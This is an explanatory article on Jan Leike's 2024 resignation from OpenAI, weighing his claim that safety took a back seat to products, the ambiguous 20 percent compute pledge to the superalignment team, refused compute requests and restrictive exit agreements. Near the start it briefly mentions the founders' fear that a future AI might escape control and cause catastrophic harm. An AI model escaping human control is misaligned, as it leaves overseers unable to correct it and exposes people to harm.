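# Jan Leike's May 2024 claim that OpenAI put products before safety

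## What Jan Leike wrote, and the job he was leaving

Jan Leike, an AI researcher, had just resigned from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, when he posted a thread about the company on X on 17 May 2024. For the previous ten months he had co-led its superalignment team, about 25 people whose job was to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than humans. The thread's best-known line is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that he doubted OpenAI was on course to be ready for the technology it was trying to build.

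### OpenAI and its aim

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Axios's *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), its founders feared that a future AI might reach broadly human ability, escape control and do catastrophic harm, and they thought a nonprofit would build it more safely than Google, whose lab then led the field. Building ever larger models proved very expensive, so OpenAI reorganised to let a commercial arm raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, whose profits were capped, while the nonprofit's board kept control. The board still has that control, at least on paper. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, describes a board that still governs the company but whose newer members press it harder for returns.

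The founders had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. OpenAI's stated aim is to build it safely. In Axios in 2024, critics repeated a long-standing complaint that OpenAI had never clearly defined AGI or explained how it would know when it had achieved it. This makes Leike's thread harder to test, since part of his complaint is that OpenAI was not preparing for AGI.

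Altman and his colleagues also believed that the best way to a safe future was to put the technology into many people's hands early, so that the public could get used to it and its flaws would show up quickly. By that reasoning, releasing ChatGPT was itself a kind of safety work, though Leike plainly did not think it was enough.

### Leike and the superalignment team

Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Leike writes on his website that the hard problem of alignment is how to train a system to follow human intent on tasks that people find difficult to judge. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which they may not be able to do when the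 system is much cleverer than they are.

Leike has a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory from the Australian National University and built an early prototype of human-feedback training at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, according to *Jan Leike*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Before he criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety, he had helped to make some of those products, working on InstructGPT (an early model trained to follow instructions), ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4.

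In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, in charge of its new superalignment team. It gave the effort four years and promised it 20 percent of the compute (computing power for training and running AI models) that the company had secured by that month.

The team planned to get AI systems to do alignment research themselves. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from that month, Leike divided research into two parts. The first is designing and running experiments, which he expected the wider machine-learning field to automate whether or not OpenAI helped. The second is judging which direction to take, which ideas might work, and what to do next once a paper is finished. He said his team's job was to automate the second part. A team that plans to train AI systems to do research and then check whether they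 can be trusted needs compute for nearly everything it does.

TIME's *Jan Leike* (2024) describes Superalignment as the most ambitious of OpenAI's three safety teams. The team's history is therefore only part of the history of safety work at the company.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he said the same day that he was leaving, as Giles reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (2023). The staff revolted, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, negotiated on Altman's behalf. Within days Altman had his job back and Sutskever had apologised.

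Accounts of the board's reasons vary. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that the directors had disagreed about the safety of OpenAI's work. Helen Toner, a former director, said more specifically at the end of May 2024 that Altman had given the board misleading information about the company's safety standards (Fortune, 2024). After the crisis, Sutskever was hardly seen, and the superalignment team appeared from the outside to have one active leader.

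### When he resigned

Reports differ by a day on when Leike announced his resignation. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, reports that he posted "I resigned" on Tuesday 14 May, straight after Sutskever announced his own departure. *OpenAI former safety leader Jan Leike joins rival AI startup Anthropic* (CNBC) puts the announcement early on 15 May. Both may be right, because a post made late on Tuesday evening in California would be dated Wednesday in New York.

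Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May and he posted the thread on Friday 17 May, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News published as *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'*. Fortune (2025) mistakenly placed his departure in "early 2024". On Monday 13 May, OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that talks in a lifelike voice. Many readers of the thread must have had the demonstration in mind, though Leike did not refer to it.

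### The thread, in order

Leike began by saying that the previous day had been his last at OpenAI. He wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do alignment research. But he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities" for some time, until they reached a "breaking point".

Leike then wrote that OpenAI should spend "much more of our bandwidth" getting ready for the next generations of models, in areas including security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness, (super)alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. He said these problems are hard to get right and added, "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there."

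Leike then wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. He said they were sometimes "struggling for compute" and that it was getting "harder and harder" to do the research.

He then wrote that building machines smarter than people is "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and that OpenAI carries "an enormous responsibility" for all of humanity. The famous sentence comes next and begins "But over the past years".

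Leike ended with an appeal, writing that everyone was "long overdue" in getting serious about the implications of AGI and that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company". In his last post, he told OpenAI's employees to "feel the AGI", which roughly means to take the prospect seriously, and said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. The word was a pointed joke, since software companies use it for releasing products.

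Some of the press coverage gets Leike's wording wrong. Goldman and Kahn's article garbles several lines that ABC News and Axios quote correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* makes a subtler mistake. It reports that Leike asked for more "computing bandwidth", but he wrote only "bandwidth". In context, that word covers people, money and management attention as well as chips, so in the passage about preparing for future models he was asking for much more than GPUs.

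Leike's often-quoted thread gives few details. He gave no figure for the compute his team received or lacked, and he identified no product that OpenAI had rushed out, no executive who had overruled anybody and no safety check that the company had skipped. He also did not mention the 20 percent pledge. Journalists connected the pledge to his complaint about compute, and they may well have been right. The Decoder inferred that OpenAI had apparently broken the pledge, and TIME mentioned it alongside his complaint in its profile that September.

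### What would confirm or weaken each charge

The thread contains three charges, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Leike's claim about compute is the narrowest. It concerns one team over a few months, and he ran that team, so he was in a position to know. The word "sometimes" narrows it further. Records of what the team requested and received would settle it. Without them, consistent accounts from several people who saw the requests would be strong evidence.

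But a shortage of chips alone would not show that OpenAI put products before safety, which is what most readers took from the complaint. The superalignment team's trouble reflects a choice if product teams got the chips they asked for while Leike's team did not, but it reflects scarcity if every group at OpenAI was short. Evidence that OpenAI turned down product teams just as often would therefore weaken the charge considerably, even though Leike's sentence would still be true as written. Evidence that his team left chips idle would refute the charge.

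The "past few months" before May 2024 came after the board crisis, when Sutskever had lost his standing with Sam Altman, whom he had helped to fire. That could explain why the team was "sailing against the wind," but this is only a guess, and Leike did not say so.

Leike's claim about culture and processes is broader and covers a longer period. "The past years" must include time well before the November crisis, and probably before the superalignment team existed, which would include the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Leike worked on both, so he was not entirely an outsider to the product side. But he was a research lead, and other people at OpenAI saw more of how it made its release decisions.

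Checking OpenAI's safety processes means finding out whether a promised review took place, whether testers had enough time, and whether managers waited for their results before setting a launch date. A document showing a skipped or hurried review would support Leike, as would matching testimony from people who were there. Safety culture is harder to assess because it consists of the habits, incentives and authority that decide whether safety concerns change what an organisation does. The most telling cases are those where a warning conflicts with a launch date. Every release that OpenAI delayed or dropped because of what its testers found counts against Leike's claim.

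Leike's claim that safety had taken a back seat to products is about their relative priority. OpenAI could have hired more safety staff and run more tests each year and still fit his description, if the pressure to release products grew faster. A long list of safety activities therefore does not rebut his claim unless it shows that the activities could stop or change a release.

Leike's claim about preparation for AGI was partly a forecast, so he hedged it with "I believe" and "I am concerned". The areas he listed involve different kinds of work. Security and confidentiality mean keeping models and secrets from thieves, monitoring means watching how systems behave and how people use them, and adversarial robustness means making models that resist attempts to trick them. He did not rank the areas or say how much OpenAI was spending on each.

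Nobody can grade the forecast directly because people disagree about what would count as AGI, but OpenAI's direction is easier to observe. It would support Leike if OpenAI later closed the teams that had this job, didn't replace staff who left them, or released more dangerous models before the matching safeguards were ready, and it would count against him if those teams grew and had real authority, and safeguards were in place before the models that needed them. The first evidence supported him, since by the day of the thread OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and was folding its work into other research groups.

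In his own farewell that week, Sutskever, the team's other leader, expressed confidence that the company's AGI would turn out "both safe and beneficial", and he praised Altman and Brockman by name. Hetzner took this to suggest that he was not leaving over safety. It is hard to know how much weight to give the farewell, because Sutskever had tried to remove Altman six months earlier and then apologised, and founders tend to be gracious when they leave. Even so, he knew the team's work as well as Leike did, and he publicly expressed the opposite view of where OpenAI was heading.

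### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman replied within the day that he was "super appreciative" of Leike's work and that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". A fuller reply, signed by both Altman and Brockman, followed on Saturday 18 May, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints it in full. They defended OpenAI's record, writing that it had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called early for international governance, done "a great deal of work" to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted a Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks before release. Future systems that take actions on a user's behalf would need "an enormous amount of foundational work" to make them safe, they wrote, and if OpenAI was slow to reach its safety bar, "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines." They closed by saying that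 there is no proven playbook for getting to AGI and that experience with real systems should guide the way.

The reply contradicts very little of what Leike wrote. Altman and Brockman did not mention compute or the superalignment team, and did not say whether product work had displaced safety work. Their claim about GPT-4 and their remark about release timelines do bear on Leike's charge about OpenAI's culture. Outsiders can compare the claim with the record and use the remark as a standard for judging every later launch. The dispute also reflects an older disagreement about strategy, which could persist even if both sides agreed on every fact about OpenAI's budget. Altman and Brockman believed that OpenAI would learn to make AI safe largely by building and releasing it, while Leike wanted much more of the safety work done before the next models came.

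### The move to Anthropic

On Tuesday 28 May, twelve days after his last day, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI founded by its former employees. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March and claimed that they outperformed GPT-4, Quartz reported. Leike said he was going there "to continue the superalignment mission". His new job was nearly the same as his old one. His team would work on techniques for helping people supervise AI on complex tasks, on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, and on automating alignment research.

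Leike's move to Anthropic somewhat damages his credibility. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and Fortune suggested that same week that distrust of Altman might be helping it recruit researchers. If Leike was already talking to Anthropic when he wrote the thread, he had a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But the move is also what one would expect if he meant what he wrote, since someone who believes his employer neglects safety will naturally look for one that neglects it less. It also fits how colleagues such as Carroll Wainwright, an OpenAI researcher, saw him. Wainwright wrote when he resigned that no one had pushed harder to make AGI safe.

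The conflict of interest matters most for the thread's claims about culture and the company's trajectory, which depend on Leike's judgement, and least for the compute shortage, which other people at OpenAI could confirm or deny. Before anyone announced Leike's new job, Altman had already conceded in public that Leike had a point.

Leike has added little since. TIME's profile in September 2024 retold his accusation, but the remarks it quotes are about research. He saw "a lot of good progress in the last year", especially in helping people give better feedback to AI models, and he expected smaller, trusted models to take over more of the work of aligning larger ones. He said the work always feels like "a race against time", though he was optimistic. In that interview he did not retract any of the charges or supply any of the figures or names that the thread had left out.

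## The promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power

Leike's thread contains no figures, so people who accuse OpenAI of giving his team too little computing power usually cite the 20 percent pledge of July 2023. The pledge was looser than it sounds. Whether OpenAI had already broken it when Leike resigned depends on how one reads two sentences. OpenAI did not explain them until a year after the pledge, and its explanation fits the original wording badly.

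### The wording

*Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's announcement of 5 July 2023, contains two different versions of the pledge. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team under Sutskever and Leike and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI deliberately chose it as a harder target than artificial general intelligence (AGI).

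The promise covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. It did not cover chips that OpenAI bought or rented later, so the promised compute would become a smaller share of the company's total as it added more. The word "secured" is vague. It might mean only machines that were already running, or it might include capacity that OpenAI had under contract but its suppliers had not yet installed. If it included uninstalled capacity, part of the promised compute did not exist yet, which would be an innocent reason for a slow start.

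The four years end in July 2027, the deadline OpenAI gave itself for solving the core technical problems. The company set no yearly minimum and published no schedule.

Readers began simplifying the pledge almost at once. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which replaces a fixed base with a much larger, growing one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that publishes a newsletter on the field, described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike himself left out the date when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

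The announcement lists Leike and Sutskever as its two authors, so Leike shares the blame for its vagueness. Oddly, his own team apparently never learned the terms of the promise he had made.

### How much OpenAI owed by May 2024

That last point comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, spoke to about six people familiar with the team four days after Leike's thread. One of them said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and then the bulk in the fourth. This is one anonymous person's account, but the published promise contains no formula either, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

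The difference between 20 and 5 percent a year comes from the word "compute", which people in AI commonly use in two ways. It can mean machines, in which case OpenAI was setting aside a fifth of its chips for four years. It can also mean an amount of computation, in which case OpenAI was setting aside a fifth of one year's supply to use over four years, which is a quarter as much computing.

Let C be the amount of computing that OpenAI's July 2023 capacity could do in a year. Leike posted his thread on 17 May 2024, 317 days, or 0.87 of a year, after the announcement. If OpenAI had provided the compute evenly within each year, it would have owed the following amounts.

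| How to read the pledge | Total over four years | Owed by 17 May 2024 | Due in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of C every year | 0.80C | about 0.17C | 0.20C |
| 5 percent of C every year | 0.20C | about 0.04C | 0.05C |
| 1 to 2 percent of C for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.20C | about 0.01C to 0.02C | 0.14C to 0.17C |

The back-loaded row assumes a total of 0.20C, which Kahn's source did not specify. If the total were 0.80C, the fourth year alone would have to supply about three quarters of C.

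OpenAI has not said how big C was. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz valued the promised 20 percent at potentially more than a billion dollars in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. If 0.20C was worth a billion dollars, then by the day of the thread OpenAI owed about $870 million worth of computing on the most generous reading of the promise and $43 million on the least generous. These numbers are very rough, but the amount due by then varies by a factor of 20 depending on the reading, so the promise was of little use as a budget.

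The New Yorker and Tech Brew reported that the team got around 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. That is far short of 20 percent a year, and also short of 5 percent a year unless OpenAI's total computing over those ten months averaged at least two and a half times C, which would have been very fast growth. But it is almost exactly the share required under the back-loaded reading. The match may not be a coincidence, since Kahn's source could have picked "1% or 2%" as an example because the team was getting roughly that much.

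All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many people took this as proof of a broken promise, which it is if OpenAI promised 20 percent every year. But if it promised 5 percent a year, the team would not have received 20 percent in any single year even if OpenAI had provided everything it promised on time.

### Could OpenAI have been saving it for later?

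There is a case for back-loading the compute. The plan in the announcement was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Such a project might well need most of its compute near the end.

Waiting would also have let OpenAI keep the promise with a smaller share of its computing power. If, for illustration, its capacity doubled every year from C in the first year, it would have 8C in the fourth. An outstanding 0.17C would take 17 percent of the first year's capacity but about 2 percent of the fourth year's. With faster growth, the share would fall faster.

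This was a bad deal for the researchers. They had four years to solve the problem, so compute that arrived in the last year would have come too late for most of the experiments meant to show which methods worked. The requests that OpenAI turned down show that they wanted more compute sooner. The word "dedicating" is also in the present tense, which hardly fits a plan that provides little of the compute until the final year.

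A serious plan to deliver most of the compute near the end of the four years would presumably have included a schedule. Kahn reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute allocations every quarter, so a four-year promise had to last through 16 rounds of budgeting. Without a schedule, managers could put off most of the compute in every round without ever deciding to drop it. That seems likelier than a secret plan to deliver most of it in 2027, though nobody outside OpenAI can rule out such a plan.

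Until July 2027, no one can prove that OpenAI has broken a back-loaded promise, because it can answer that the rest of the compute is coming. That answer fails only if OpenAI promised the compute to the superalignment team itself, since it dissolved the team in May 2024 and the team can't receive compute in the fourth year.

### Who was to receive the compute

The announcement's opening paragraph supports the team's claim to the compute. OpenAI introduced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, called them "this effort", and then invited researchers and engineers to join. Anyone reading it as a job advertisement, which it partly was, would have assumed the compute was for the team they would be joining. The Center for AI Safety read it that way in 2023, and Kahn and the New Yorker's reporters did so later.

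The second version is broader because it promises the compute for superintelligence alignment, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to deploying them. Under this wording, other groups could use part of the 20 percent for that work.

Neither version covers safety work in general. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping a scammer, for example, is safety work but would not count as progress on aligning superintelligence.

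The text is therefore best read as promising the compute to the problem, with the team as its main but not its only user. This gives OpenAI a partial defence, since it could have given the team less than the promised amount and still kept its word. But if the pledge was on track at 5 percent a year, other teams must have been using more compute on superintelligence alignment than the team OpenAI had set up for that purpose, which would be strange if that team was its chief bet.

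### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024 five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter with 12 questions (US Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating instead.

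The senators cited both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article, so they had the exact wording, but they left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety". This let OpenAI answer yes about safety research in general without saying anything about the superalignment team. The senators also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the lawmakers on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would keep its promise to put 20 percent of its computing resources into safety-related research "over multiple years". Kwon's own wording was more careful. He referred to the computing resources OpenAI "had secured", which keeps 2023 as the base for the 20 percent, and wrote that the company had always intended the commitment for safety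 efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team". He gave no figure in that passage for what OpenAI had spent in the first year.

Altman repeated the claim the next day in a post on X, which NDTV reproduced. "As we said last July", he wrote, OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work "across the entire company".

OpenAI's July 2023 promise was different. It was for 20 percent, not "at least" 20 percent, so that change favours the public. The other changes favour OpenAI. Altman left out that the 20 percent applied only to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so a casual reader would think he meant a fifth of all the computing power the company owned. He also dropped the time limit, while Kwon changed it from four years to a multi-year period with no stated end. Both men replaced superintelligence alignment with safety efforts of any kind,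 which the original announcement had treated as separate work.

Widening the pledge this way makes it very hard to break. For example, training with human feedback makes ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests and also makes it a better product, so OpenAI would have to decide how much of that computing counted as safety. With a generous definition of safety and a fast-growing stock of chips, the company might use 0.20C on safety over four years without changing its plans. Such a promise would hardly have been worth announcing in 2023 as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took superintelligence.

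The timing also counts against OpenAI. Altman and Brockman did not mention the pledge when they answered Leike in May, and the company gave Kahn no comment that same week. OpenAI could have made an easy and fairly strong rebuttal then by saying that the 20 percent had always been for the whole company. Kwon made that point ten weeks later, when the team was gone.

### What staff thought they had been promised

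The people Kahn interviewed all compared the team's allocation with the 20 percent, which makes sense only if they thought the pledge was at least mainly for that team. They were anonymous, and some had a grievance. But they also told him they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company, which gave them reason to keep quiet.

A conversation that the New Yorker reported is a better clue. According to the passage thezvi quotes, Leike complained about the shortage to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had understood the pledge as company-wide, or as due mostly in 2027, the obvious reply would have been to say so. By calling it unrealistic, she conceded that OpenAI had promised something close to what he was asking for. But this is a second-hand report of a private conversation,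 and Murati may remember it differently.

Leike also told the New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool". In the quoted passage, his remark comes right after the announcement of the team and its 20 percent, so "it" probably refers to both. He meant that the project kept people at OpenAI who might otherwise have left. According to the magazine, Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize, but in several meetings in the spring of 2023 he stopped mentioning it and argued for an in-house team. Such a team gave researchers who worried about superintelligence a reason to stay.

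Thezvi concludes that superalignment was "always fake", and argues that making a promise unprompted, letting people act on it and then calling it unrealistic is worse than never making it. The complaint about reliance is fair, because people chose where to work partly because of the announcement and could not get the year back when the compute didn't come. But "always fake" goes too far. The team had staff and published research, and a company can make a promise sincerely while noticing that it helps to keep staff. Leike's remark, made two years after he left and while he was working for a competitor, is about the promise's effect and doesn't establish what Altman intended in 2023.

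### The pledge since August 2024

The latest known statement from OpenAI about the pledge is Altman's post of 1 August 2024. As of October 2026, no company figures had been found for how much computing power it had put toward the pledge, though it may have published some. The original announcement, with both versions of the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026.

The four-year period ends on 5 July 2027. To show that it had kept its promise, OpenAI would have to disclose how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it had used since then, and which work it was counting. The 2023 figure can't be very sensitive by now, because it describes the chips of three years ago. Disclosing which work counted would be the most revealing, because it would show whether OpenAI was measuring itself against the problem it named in 2023 or the much easier standard that Kwon and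 Altman put forward a year later.

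## The refused requests for computing power

Without company figures, outsiders know about the superalignment team's supply of chips mainly from people who worked on the team or near it. Some of them talked to three publications between May 2024 and April 2026. They agree that the team got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised, but disagree about when the trouble began. OpenAI disputes one of the reasons they give for it.

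### How OpenAI shared out its chips

According to Kahn, OpenAI set regular budgets for researchers' computing power and reassessed them every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra capacity on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

Flex compute matters because a research team's needs can grow between budget rounds. If an experiment works in the second week of a quarter, the natural next step is to repeat it on a larger model, which can take many times as much computing power. Without flex compute, the team has to wait for the next budget round and compete with other teams.

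Kahn's sources said executives routinely rejected the superalignment team's flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. It is unclear how much McGrew himself decided. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

McGrew ran research, not products. OpenAI needed its GPUs to run ChatGPT, train its next models and conduct experiments, so it could have turned down a request from Leike's team in favor of another research project as easily as in favor of ChatGPT.

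Any company with limited spare capacity has to turn down some requests for it, so a refusal is not scandalous in itself. These refusals are harder to defend because, according to the same sources, the team's regular budget was also far below what OpenAI had promised. But Kahn doesn't report how many requests the team made, how big they were or what reasons OpenAI gave for refusing them. "Routinely" could mean that it refused most of them or nearly all.

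### Who said what

TechCrunch, a technology news site, relied on one person on the team for its May 2024 report. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* summarises that report as saying that the promised compute never arrived and that the team could not do its job properly without it. Kahn had about six sources familiar with the team's work. In the passage that thezvi quotes, The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz relied on four people who had worked on or closely with the team, and also quoted a researcher on the team.

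The claims do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Who made it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| The team never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute | All of Kahn's sources, about six people | OpenAI gave Kahn no comment |
| Executives routinely refused flex requests | Kahn's sources | McGrew and Murati gave Kahn no comment |
| Access got worse after November 2023 | Five of Kahn's sources | One source, who said the problems were there from the start |
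| The shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas | One of Kahn's sources | Nobody on record |
| The team got 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute | Four people, in the New Yorker | Nobody in the passage thezvi quotes |
| Most of that was on the oldest chips | One researcher, in the New Yorker | Nobody in the passage thezvi quotes |
| OpenAI kept better hardware for profit-making work | Researchers on the team, as their belief | OpenAI |

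These sources may overlap, so they can't simply be added up. TechCrunch's source and the New Yorker's four may all be among the people Kahn interviewed, and the researcher who described the old chips may be one of the four. The total could be anywhere from six to twelve, and even six is a lot for a team of about 25. Leike may also be one of them. He spoke to the New Yorker on the record about the pledge, and if he also supplied the 1 to 2 percent figure, that figure is not fully independent of the complaint it seems to confirm.

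There is less evidence than the amount of coverage suggests. Quartz retold Kahn's findings, Tech Brew retold the New Yorker's and The Blaze retold TechCrunch's, and none added a new witness. Still, three sets of reporters heard much the same story over two years, and OpenAI apparently never responded with a figure of its own.

### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or both. OpenAI required departing employees to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. It could take back their vested equity if they criticised the company in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI had also told employees that they would forfeit the equity if they refused to sign.

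*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about a later departure, describes these agreements as lifelong and dates the practice to at least 2019. It adds that the equity was most of what many employees had earned at the company. The terms became public the day after Leike's last day because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit, refused to sign and described them to Kelsey Piper of Vox. Leike posted his thread the same day. The agreements might explain why he gave no figures, but this is a guess, and ordinary confidentiality would explain it just as well.

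Altman responded on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never tried to claw back anyone's vested equity, that it was already fixing its exit paperwork, and that worried former employees could come to him to have their agreements changed. That OpenAI never used the clause is a weak defence, since such a threat works best when nobody tests it. Altman was chief executive for nearly all the years in which the company is known to have used these terms, so if he didn't know about them, he had paid little attention to what his staff had to sign.

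OpenAI did change course. In May and July 2024, it told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, regardless of what they had signed, and it updated its documents. Bloomberg reported that Kwon, in his July letter to the senators, also promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except in specific cases where the company and the employee had each promised not to disparage the other.

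This left at least one gap, because a former employee could keep every share and still lose out if OpenAI excluded them from a sale. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so employees who wanted cash generally had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company let them sell to chosen investors. In the letter that prompted Kwon's reply, US senators asked about this, and he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity. Senator Grassley raised a different concern that summer, that OpenAI's agreements might be keeping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

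By January 2026 OpenAI had addressed Grassley's worry, at least on paper. OpenAI (2026) published a Raising Concerns Policy that allows employees to report to government agencies and forbids the company to retaliate. But confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, and a company could easily argue that how it divides its chips is one. That may be why the New Yorker's four sources were unnamed in 2026, long after the threat to their equity had gone.

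We can infer almost nothing from the rest of the team's silence because, under the agreements, satisfied and frightened employees would have been equally quiet. No one outside the company can tell whether a given source read McGrew's refusals or heard about them from someone else.

### What 1 to 2 percent amounts to

The New Yorker's figure is the only one for the team's actual share, but it can't be compared directly with the promised 20 percent because it is a share of the company's compute at the time, while the promise was based on the July 2023 stock. The company was adding chips quickly, so 1 percent of the total in 2024 was more computing power than 1 percent of that stock.

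To express the team's computing power as a share of the July 2023 stock, its share of the total is multiplied by the total's growth factor since then. A team with 2 percent of the total has the equivalent of 5 percent of the July 2023 stock if the total has grown to 2.5 times its size, and 20 percent if it has grown tenfold. For a team with 1 percent, the total must have grown fivefold to reach 5 percent and twentyfold to reach 20 percent.

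OpenAI's chief financial officer, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts in 2024. The figures are annual and measure electrical power, so they can't show how much compute the company had in a particular month. But if capacity grew steadily, tripling each year, it would have been about 2.6 times its July 2023 level when Leike posted his thread, and would have averaged about 1.7 times that level over the ten months before.

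| Total compute relative to July 2023 | 1 percent of the total, as a share of the July 2023 stock | 2 percent of the total, as a share of the July 2023 stock |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 1.7 times (estimated average to May 2024) | 1.7 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 2.6 times (estimate for May 2024) | 2.6 percent | 5.2 percent |
| 5 times | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 times | 10 percent | 20 percent |

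On these estimates, the team had received between a third and two thirds of the compute OpenAI owed it by May 2024 if the pledge meant 5 percent a year, and between 8 and 17 percent if it meant 20 percent a year. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it was roughly on schedule.

Power is an imperfect measure of computing because newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing may well have grown faster than its electricity use. This could help the company's case, but probably not enough. For 2 percent of the total to average 5 percent of the old stock over those ten months, computing would have had to grow more than sixfold a year, and for 1 percent, more than twentyfold.

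It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the four people were describing the whole ten months or one bad quarter, and whether they were counting chips, hours or computation. Under OpenAI's wording, work elsewhere in the company may also have counted towards the pledge.

### The oldest chips

The researcher quoted in the New Yorker said that most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips", a cluster being a large group of chips wired together to work on one job. If the 1 to 2 percent is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was smaller, because the hardware was old. For example, if a chip on the oldest cluster did half the work of an average one, a team with 2 percent of the chips, all of them old, would have had about 1 percent of the computing power.

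Old chips can also limit what a team can research. The newest models are often too large to run well on older hardware, and the team's subject was how to control models more capable than existing ones.

OpenAI had promised the team part of the compute it had secured by July 2023. By the spring of 2024, chips from that stock were bound to be older than the ones it had bought since, so OpenAI could have kept strictly to its promise while providing only older chips. But it would then have owed the team many more of them.

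OpenAI denies that it reserved superior hardware for profit-making activities. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the denial comes directly after the researchers' belief about why they had poor chips, and it doesn't address the 1 to 2 percent figure or the old cluster. OpenAI was therefore rejecting the alleged motive but not, at least in that passage, the account of what the team had to work with.

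The denial may be true in a narrow sense. Friar wrote in 2026 that OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. If it already did so in 2024, the best chips went to training new models, which earn nothing until the company releases them. OpenAI could call that allocation research, while a researcher stuck on the old cluster could call the same allocation product development.

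### Before and after November 2023

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. A sixth disagreed, saying the problems had plagued the team from the beginning. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a shortage that existed from the start could still have worsened later. Leike's phrase "getting harder and harder" fits either account.

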